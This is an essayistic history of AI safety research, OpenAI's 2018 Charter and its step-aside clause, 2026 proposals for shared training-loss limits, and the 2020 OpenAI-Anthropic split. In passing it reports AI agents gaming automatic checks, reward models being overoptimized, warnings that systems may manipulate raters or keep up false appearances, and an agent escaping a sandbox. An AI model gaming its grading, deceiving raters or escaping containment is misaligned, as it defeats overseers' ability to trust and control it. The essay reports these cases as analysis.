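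Making this bet meant expecting that AI would eventually do work that people can't check. The scaling view made that seem nearer and suggested that experiments on existing networks would still be relevant when it happened, but a researcher could make the bet without holding that view. DeepMind expected AGI to require new algorithms, and Leike and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their scheme would work with whatever learning method came next. Shane Legg, who had been forecasting AGI since before AlexNet, co-wrote both that paper and the 2017 one on human preferences.

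MIRI's researchers doubted that anyone could make such systems safe by improving their training. Many thought that an aligned AI would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, so the institute worked mainly on mathematics and logic. Amodei told Wiblin that he was "pretty suspicious" of research without experiments to correct it, because people fool themselves easily. MIRI could answer that a reassuring experiment on a weak system can easily fool people too.

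The division was only partial. Taylor (2016) and colleagues at MIRI described eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems, and MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk at an effective altruism conference that year, began from the premise that AGI might have much in common with existing methods. MIRI also saw the problem of badly chosen goals much as Amodei did. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates the problem with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. But Taylor set a stricter standard for solutions. They had to work on systems far more capable than those of the time, and they couldn't depend on a system never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy.

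Yudkowsky applied a similar standard to amplification. He thought that training a system for some purpose produces one that mostly fits the purpose but deviates in odd ways, and he doubted that anyone could build a large, reliable system out of such parts. Christiano hoped that each system in the chain could supervise the next well enough to keep deviations under control. They disagreed about whether errors shrink or grow from one step to the next. DeepMind's team had left the same question open, and it couldn't be settled by testing amplification on five puzzles with perfect instructions.

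### Did the research speed up AI?

A method that makes AI do what people want also makes it easier to sell, so safety work can speed up AI development. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that his own work might do this, though he thought the effect was minor. The objection became much more serious after ChatGPT's success. A commenter on Christiano's defence of his work argued that human feedback was roughly the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, advancing AI as much as about $10 billion of investment would have. The commenter added that no lab except Anthropic had built its own version of the method in the meantime.

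Christiano replied that ChatGPT had surprised people mainly because they hadn't noticed how good language models already were, and because it was easy to use. He thought OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same effect by training a model to imitate good conversations. He wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that others would have developed training from human feedback anyway, and that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have arrived at it or something equally good. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also argued that keeping AI clumsy would only hide its abilities for a while and make the eventual catch-up more abrupt.

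He is plausibly right that somebody else would have done it, since the method is simple and customers want its results. His claim that imitation works nearly as well is harder to reconcile with his own team's finding that training on human feedback improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did. However, the imitation model in that experiment was trained to imitate ordinary Reddit users, and it might have done much better with carefully written examples. His estimate of a few days is a guess that nobody can check. He also judged the work by what it made possible, so whether it was worthwhile depends partly on how much progress has been made since on the harder problems.

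### The bets by 2026

Learning from human feedback succeeded as engineering. In just over five years, it went from teaching a simulated robot to do backflips to training a product used all over the world. But a gap has persisted between what people want and what the reward model learns. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how true quality typically rises at first as a model trains against a fixed reward model, then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more data reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The same is true of combining several reward models, which Christiano and colleagues were already doing in 2017.

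It is harder to say whether people can supervise work they can't judge unaided. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues classed tasks with automatic checks, such as much of mathematics and programming, as the easy case. They designed amplification for policy decisions and other work with no such check. Success at proving theorems is therefore weak evidence about whether the 2018 schemes would work where they are most needed.

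AI systems can also game automatic checks. LeCun said the agents in the Hugging Face hack had only done what they were asked, and he blamed the engineers. Nine years earlier, Amodei had described the boat in the lagoon in nearly the same way to illustrate why the problem is hard.

Christiano has become more worried. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He, Shlegeris and Amodei had warned in 2018 that a system trained to maximise users' satisfaction might learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving it high ratings. The timing fits his 2016 argument that known methods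 might produce human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

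## Short timelines in the 2018 OpenAI Charter

Christiano's estimate of 10 to 20 years was one researcher's guess. In April 2018 OpenAI, as an organisation, committed in its Charter to a course of action if another lab came within about two years of AGI. The Charter is a statement of principles, about a page long and still on OpenAI's website. The commitment gives some evidence of which timelines OpenAI took seriously, but it isn't a forecast.

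### What OpenAI committed to

The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This was a lower bar than in the 2016 survey, which had asked researchers when machines would beat people at every task. The Charter didn't explain how to measure "most". Software that did all office work but no nursing or plumbing might meet the definition if one counts wages but not if one counts jobs. In their March 2019 post *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever replaced "highly autonomous systems" with the looser "automated systems". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) took the definition to mean that OpenAI wanted machines smarter than people, and called the lab "all-in on AGI".

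OpenAI planned to build safe AGI itself, but said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. The charter lists OpenAI's commitments under four headings.

Under the Charter's first heading, "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Its founders had argued over that danger in 2017, when Musk wanted control of the lab. OpenAI also said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers.

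The Charter's "Long-term safety" section committed OpenAI to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other labs to adopt it. OpenAI was worried that the late stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested a "better-than-even chance" of success within two years as a typical trigger.

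In the "Technical leadership" section, however, OpenAI said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. A lab that has to stay ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry, so OpenAI was promising to avoid a race in the final stage of AI development while adding to one in the meantime. Someone who thinks that only leading labs get listened to will accept that tradeoff, though Hoffman had objected to it a year earlier.

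In the Charter's last section, on cooperation, OpenAI said it then published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to make it publish less. It planned to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. Sutskever had predicted the same change in his January 2016 email to Musk, but the Charter leaves out his remark about recruitment.

### Who wrote it

The Charter names no author. OpenAI described it as a strategy refined over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. The nearest known precursor to the promise is what Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 about close races. That makes him a likely contributor, but it doesn't show that he drafted the clause.

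The Charter doesn't reveal what Amodei or Sutskever personally expected. OpenAI's staff disagreed about the future, and in 2017 many of them doubted that anyone could usefully work on safety yet. A text that such a group can accept will be vaguer than its most worried members would like. On timing, the Charter says only that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain".

### A condition, not a forecast

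The two-year figure in the Charter is part of a condition under which OpenAI would act, not an estimate of how likely that condition is to be met. A researcher who thought AGI had a 2% chance of arriving in any given year would put the chance over the next two years at about 4%, far below the 50% trigger, and could still have signed the Charter in good faith. The commitment would apply only if some project's chance of building AGI within two years rose above 50%, whether that happened in 2025 or in 2090.

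Few organisations write procedures for events they expect to be a century away, so at least some of the people behind the clause probably thought the situation could arise while they still worked at OpenAI. They also seem to have thought 2018 was too early for it, since the clause is about "late-stage" development.

The Charter's trigger depends on people being able to tell two years in advance that AGI is more likely than not. In the "hard takeoff" that Bostrom described, there might be no such warning. The trigger fits better with the scaling view, in which a lab can plan for AGI by measuring compute and data. This fit is only suggestive, because a lab with a working prototype could also expect success within two years, whatever method it had used.

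Statements by individual staff members around that time fit this reading. Sutskever, in a July 2017 schedule, and Brockman, in a January 2018 email, both treated AGI within a decade as a serious possibility, while Amodei had sounded more reserved in his interview with Wiblin. Hao's February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review also reported an internal poll on when AGI would arrive. The poll is weaker evidence about the Charter because it became public almost two years later, after GPT-2, and because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a lab trying to build it.

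The Charter's timing also limits its value as evidence of how scaling trends affected views on AI risk. OpenAI published it a month before "AI and Compute" and two months before GPT-1. OpenAI had by then seen the first Dota results and the need for larger experiments, but no language model that could do a dozen tasks. The Charter gives no technical reason for thinking AGI might be near. OpenAI was worried about a race to develop AGI, which Altman and Musk had discussed since 2015 with Google in mind.

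### Whether the promise could work

The Charter doesn't say who decides whether a rival is close to building AGI. OpenAI would know its own results much better than anybody else's. A rival that was close might hide it for commercial reasons, and one that wasn't might exaggerate, since persuading OpenAI to stop would remove a competitor. OpenAI's own survival would also depend on its judgment.

"Value-aligned" is just as open to interpretation. It might mean that a project wants AGI to benefit everyone, or that it shares OpenAI's views about how to bring that about. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, whose chief scientist had worried about AGI since before OpenAI was founded. But Brockman and Sutskever had written seven months before the Charter that they feared DeepMind's chief executive might create an AGI dictatorship. If even DeepMind didn't qualify, it's hard to think of a lab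 at the time that would have.

The most serious gap concerns a close race. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a project that gets near AGI "before we do". This promise is easy to apply when one lab is clearly ahead, but it probably matters least then, because the leader has time to be careful. If two labs are level, each can say that the other isn't ahead, and neither has to stop. The promise also doesn't apply if the leading project is reckless, so OpenAI would be free to race it.

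The text also does little to bind OpenAI. The Charter says "we commit", but it leaves the specifics to later agreements and states only what a typical trigger "might be". It names no outside judge and no penalty. OpenAI says its main duty is to humanity, but the Charter gives people no way to enforce that duty.

A critic who holds the interest-based account could also point out that the promise required no sacrifice in 2018, when no lab was close to AGI, and that it helped OpenAI keep the moral high ground that Brockman valued. But staff and critics can quote a public promise later, and a lab that cared only about its image could have chosen words less likely to embarrass it. The promise might also have reduced the pressure to cut corners, but only if several labs had made the same promise and believed one another.

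### What became of it

OpenAI was still citing the clause in 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, together with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Later that year, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might need something like a global surveillance regime. The two positions are compatible, since one lab can step aside without anyone stopping the technology, but a lab could readily use the second to justify continuing its own work.

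OpenAI also rewrote the mission statement in its tax filings. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company had removed the word "safely". The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the changes year by year and found that in 2024 OpenAI had cut the statement to one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That sentence is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter, which doesn't contain the word "safely" either, though critics took the change as a retreat from safety. The Charter's safety commitments come after its mission, so whether OpenAI still holds to them matters more than the new wording.

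*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability as OpenAI's new principles. It contains no promise to stop competing with anyone. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. It also quoted a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring.

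Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he mentioned neither the Charter nor the clause. The Charter is still online, so a reader can't tell from the two texts whether OpenAI has withdrawn the promise in the clause or just stopped repeating it.

Some people think the promise already applies. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises a commentator's argument that OpenAI should surrender the race to Anthropic, because Anthropic's safety-focused culture and training methods make it the kind of project the Charter describes. Anthropic arguably counts as safety-conscious, and by late 2026 it is reasonable to think there is a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years. The argument is weakest on "before we do", because the clause does not cover a level race.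 OpenAI's best models are about as capable as Anthropic's, so OpenAI can answer that nobody has got there first.

### Training loss as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different way to avoid a race. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that labs should compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and its logarithm is the loss that Kaplan and colleagues plotted in their 2020 scaling laws. The German journalist Patrick Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that the essay addressed how to measure the speed of AI development, a question left open since Amodei called in September for labs to slow down together.

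Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for loss on its internal source code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. Small changes in average prediction again went with very large changes in ability. At a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, the probability would be about 50%.

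The old power law gives a rough idea of how such a limit would slow progress. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.69 takes (0.76/0.69)^20, or about seven times as much compute. The real number could be quite different, because the exponent came from web text and researchers have since improved their methods. Those improvements are one reason to limit loss instead of compute. A lab that learned to train twice as efficiently could reach a lower loss under a fixed compute limit, but under a loss limit it would only reach the limit sooner. An employee of the evaluation group METR made this point in a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

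Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Altman and Brockman turned the idea into a policy proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that Altman and Brockman didn't say where to set it, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

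Downes is right about the current text, but the proposal addresses the Charter's worst gap. In 2018 OpenAI imagined one careful project pulling ahead and the others giving way. Shared limits would apply to evenly matched labs, and no lab would have to admit that it was losing. A measured loss is also easier to argue about than whether a rival is "value-aligned". The drawback is that the limits require agreement, whereas OpenAI could have kept its old promise alone. According to Constantin, OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a sandbox, "at a real competitive cost", and argued that cautious labs get left behind without shared rules.

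Amodei acted first, announcing on the same day as Altman and Brockman's post that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who had done the most to make loss well known, published the most detailed criticism on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but he thought it had three drawbacks as a limit.

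Loss doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. thezvi points out that on OpenAI's own curve, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. This supports Kaplan, because loss alone would have shown almost no progress in that time.

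Kaplan next objected that labs could cheat. They could adjust their training to make the reported loss worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Comparing labs is difficult even when they are all honest. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. A common test set would help, but a lab that knew its contents could deliberately train for it or avoid doing so.

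Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push labs to spend more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with the wrong goals. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the proposed limit could make AI less safe at any given level of ability. Researchers had worried about this kind of failure, which loss curves don't show, since the example of the boat in the lagoon.

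None of this contradicts the 2020 paper, in which Kaplan and his colleagues left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree partly about which other measurements to add. Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is the most relevant to the Charter's two-year test, because a lab whose models do much of its research has a better reason to expect AGI soon than a lab that has only lowered its loss again. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the evidence is inside the lab.

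## Release decisions, computing budgets and the 2020 split at OpenAI

OpenAI's decision about whether to publish GPT-2 was the first of several in 2019 and 2020 about what to release, whose money to take and who should be in charge. These decisions had helped split the company by the end of 2020.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but held back all except the smallest of its four versions.

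| Release date | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million (first reported as 117 million) |
| May 2019 | 355 million (first reported as 345 million) |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It cited the warning in its Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It also called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that other groups could train a similar model, but hoped the delay would give researchers time to agree on when to withhold one. Withholding GPT-2 was partly practice for handling more dangerous models, which implies that OpenAI expected such models to come.

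Many researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce the results. OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before the announcement, and much of the resulting coverage was about a model too dangerous to release.

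Others soon trained their own versions of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his but held it back after talking to OpenAI's staff. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released a model as large as the biggest GPT-2 and estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI said that month it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated its work.

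When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI thought was too low to rely on without other checks.

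The lack of misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to delay releasing GPT-2, because the delay may have prevented it or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The small difference in credibility suggests that holding back the largest version from August to November achieved little. But Leahy's decision shows that a lab could persuade at least one outsider to be cautious.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's billion

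A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, saying it would have to spend billions of dollars in the coming years on cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Its reasoning, based on this statement and the Charter, was that a lab has to be at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out, that staying there takes enormous amounts of compute, and that donors won't pay for it.

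OpenAI compromised by capping investors' profits. Investors in the first round could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit, which kept control, would receive anything beyond that. A $10 million stake could therefore pay out $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the columnist Matt Levine's joke about OpenAI reaching the cap, in which the board hands investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for humanity.

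In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said selling a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would have changed its focus. It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner, though Microsoft's rights didn't extend to AGI.

Amodei's main objection concerned the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI. According to the journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for his book *The AGI Chronicles*, Amodei wanted to make sure that Microsoft couldn't veto a future acquisition of OpenAI, since an acquisition was the most likely way to join forces with another lab. Altman told him that Microsoft wouldn't agree. Amodei later considered this one of the times Altman had misled him, according to *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*,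 a Chinese summary of Roose's reporting by 龙.

The clause promising that OpenAI would step aside was worth disputing, because OpenAI's argument for taking investment was weakest there. A lab may need billions of dollars to stay at the frontier, but its investors will want it to win, and the promise means little if they can block it.

The safeguards of 2019 didn't last. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation that has no profit cap. This kind of business must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The AGI clause in the Microsoft deal ended in April 2026.

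### GPT-3 and the paid interface

OpenAI's leaders backed the scaling view by committing over half of the company's compute to GPT-3. According to Big Technology, the model was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 and cost tens of millions of dollars. The scaling laws gave Amodei a strong case for building GPT-3, and he had been making a version of that case for some time. 龙 reports that his "Big Blob" memo was 26 pages long and dates it to 2017.

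Giving one project so much compute left less for other projects. When Altman promoted Amodei to vice president of research in November 2019, he told the board by email that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The email appears in a Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through a paid interface. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and got back the model's continuation, but they never received the model. OpenAI said the income would help pay for research and that few companies could run such a large model. OpenAI could also cut off anyone who misused GPT-3, whereas nobody can recall a model once it has been published. In September OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model, and Musk complained that Microsoft had essentially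 captured OpenAI.

The paid interface improved on the staged release of GPT-2 because it let OpenAI keep control of the model after launch. It also kept rivals from copying the model and brought in revenue, so it is unclear from the decision whether control or commercial advantage mattered more to OpenAI.

Its value for safety depended on checking who the customers were. During the private test, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers. According to 龙, Amodei later said he had discovered a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. If that's true, the person in charge of building GPT-3 didn't know everyone who was using it. Amodei told Big Technology that decisions about releases, staff and the company's public image "are not things that you control just by training the models".

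### The departures of December 2020

Relations had been bad for years. In 2017 OpenAI fired 10% to 20% of its roughly 60 employees after Musk asked for a list of what each person had contributed, and Amodei thought this needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him if he did a bad job, according to To Vima.

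Brockman later wanted to join the language project that grew out of Radford's work. Daniela Amodei, who led it with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Dario Amodei told staff at a meeting that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford. Brockman did not join the project.

In early 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. In March the executives reviewed one another's work, and Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. Altman had read Brockman's review beforehand and called it "tough but fair".

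By late 2020 a group was using a private chat channel to plan a new company, including which researchers to take, where to find money and how many GPUs they would need. 凤凰网's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose's reporting, says they called the exit talks "The Divorce". The two sides negotiated over how many employees could leave, how long they would be barred from poaching each other's staff, and whether the departing group could take internal research. In December seven people announced their resignations at a company video meeting. Clark typed that he loved everyone, and then OpenAI removed all seven from the call and locked their laptops.

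Others soon followed. The new company, Anthropic, planned to build leading language models, adopt safety practices that would put pressure on other labs, and publish what it learned, except for the core technical details. It was a public benefit corporation from the start. Several early investors were effective altruists, including Sam Bankman-Fried, who invested a reported $500 million from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, before it collapsed. Amodei kept him off the board and gave him non-voting shares.

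### Why they left

Amodei has explained the split by saying that he believed in both scaling and safety. He told CFR that OpenAI's leaders accepted the scaling hypothesis but didn't seem to take seriously what it implied about building the technology carefully. Daniela Amodei said in a conversation published by McDowell (2026) that the founders were "running towards something" more than running away.

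The best support for this explanation is an email Amodei wrote in December 2017, three years before the split. That year OpenAI's leaders had discussed raising money from governments in return for access to AGI. To Vima traces the idea to a presentation by an adviser Amodei had hired, who wanted labs and governments to coordinate. In its account, Brockman saw the proposal as a way to raise money and suggested selling to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council to avoid upsetting the balance between them. But Roose's sources say Brockman and Sutskever devised a plan for an auction, reasoning that governments would eventually seize AGI anyway. Amodei wrote to both men that the plan would worsen an arms race and could lead to human rights abuses. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

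Amodei had therefore objected to a race in writing long before he had his own company. But when Altman came to his house to ask him to stay in 2020, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman. These terms concerned authority rather than safety policy, and they fit the view of colleagues who thought he was using safety to gain control. He also cared about credit. He was angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, and annoyed that Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than Amodei had.

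Ambition and fear are hard to separate in the split. Someone who expects a technology to decide humanity's future, and doesn't trust the person running the lab, has a safety reason to want that person's power. Sutskever, who stayed, also came to distrust Altman and helped remove him in November 2023. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified Anthropic was at first excited about a merger at the time, which could have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

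The most disputed explanation for the split is disagreement over commercial terms. Amodei told Fridman that his group did not leave because of the Microsoft deal or because it disliked commercialisation, and pointed out that the group had built the model OpenAI sold. Roose's sources, as 龙 reports them, say Amodei did resent the decision to commercialise. A memo from his last weeks at OpenAI supports a position between these two accounts. In it, he divided AI companies into those that mainly sell products and those that mainly do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers, and said the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

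Anthropic's later choices make it unlikely that commerce itself caused the split. Anthropic sells access to its models and has taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. OpenAI's spokesperson told Big Technology that its decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had "become standard across the industry, including at Anthropic".

Much of this evidence comes from people who took sides and were recalling events several years later. The Decoder's account of the conflict begins with an argument about whom to warn about what was coming. Brockman wanted to tell the whole American public, while Amodei wanted to tell the government first. The Decoder therefore oversimplifies when it presents the conflict as one between caution and growth from 2016 onwards.

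Distrust is probably the best explanation for the break, since it appears in every account and the two sides couldn't settle it by compromise. Belief in scaling explains why the distrust mattered so much, but not who left, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever believed in it too and stayed.

### Building the frontier to make it safer

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started another frontier lab. They argued that powerful AI was coming whatever they did, that safety researchers needed to work on the strongest models, and that rivals would more readily copy a successful company than listen to a critic. Dario Amodei told Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave and run a "clean experiment".

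Part of this has worked. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Christiano's work on human feedback also supports the case for having strong language models, because it had to wait for better ones.

The strongest evidence of the founders' good faith is that Anthropic delayed releasing Claude. It had a version ready shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back for about six months. Amodei told CFR that the company was unsure whether the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. He thinks the delay hurt Anthropic commercially.

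The same episode also supports the critics' case. One lab's restraint didn't prevent the race, because ChatGPT came out anyway. Google, which had mostly held back on the transformer, announced a rival chatbot about ten weeks later. Microsoft expanded its investment in OpenAI by as much as $10 billion, and Fortune reported in January 2023 that some critics considered the release of ChatGPT itself dangerous. ChatGPT was built on the GPT-3 line of models, which Amodei's group had done much to create.

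The group's published scaling laws also helped competitors plan large models, and GPT-3's results gave them evidence that such models were worth building. Within two years of the GPT-3 paper, Microsoft and Nvidia had jointly trained a model with 530 billion parameters, DeepMind one with 280 billion and Google one with 540 billion.

Defenders can answer that others were already scaling up. Google had an 11-billion-parameter language model in October 2019, and Microsoft had a 17-billion-parameter one in February 2020, before GPT-3 appeared. But both came after GPT-2, so OpenAI may have influenced them. The dispute depends on how long Google would have waited without pressure to compete, which nobody can measure. Even a delay of two or three years could have been valuable if safety researchers had used it well.

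Building at the frontier also makes a lab's warnings less believable. Newton (2026) notes in *The AI safety vibe shift* that when AI companies talk about danger, they can reasonably be accused of marketing or of trying to shape regulation in their favour. Newton thinks this helps explain why most people dismissed the risk for years. This is a serious drawback for a lab that builds at the frontier to gain influence.

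Commercial pressure has also grown. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the labs are more afraid than ever but that their founding terms leave none of them able to stop. Daniela Amodei argues that safety and revenue don't usually conflict, because businesses want reliable models. She told the Stanford audience that the tension is now about time, and cited a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its potential for cyberattacks, although customers wanted it.

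Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. Each of the seven founders held stock worth more than $20 billion. Eleven days later the company announced a delay to its next model.
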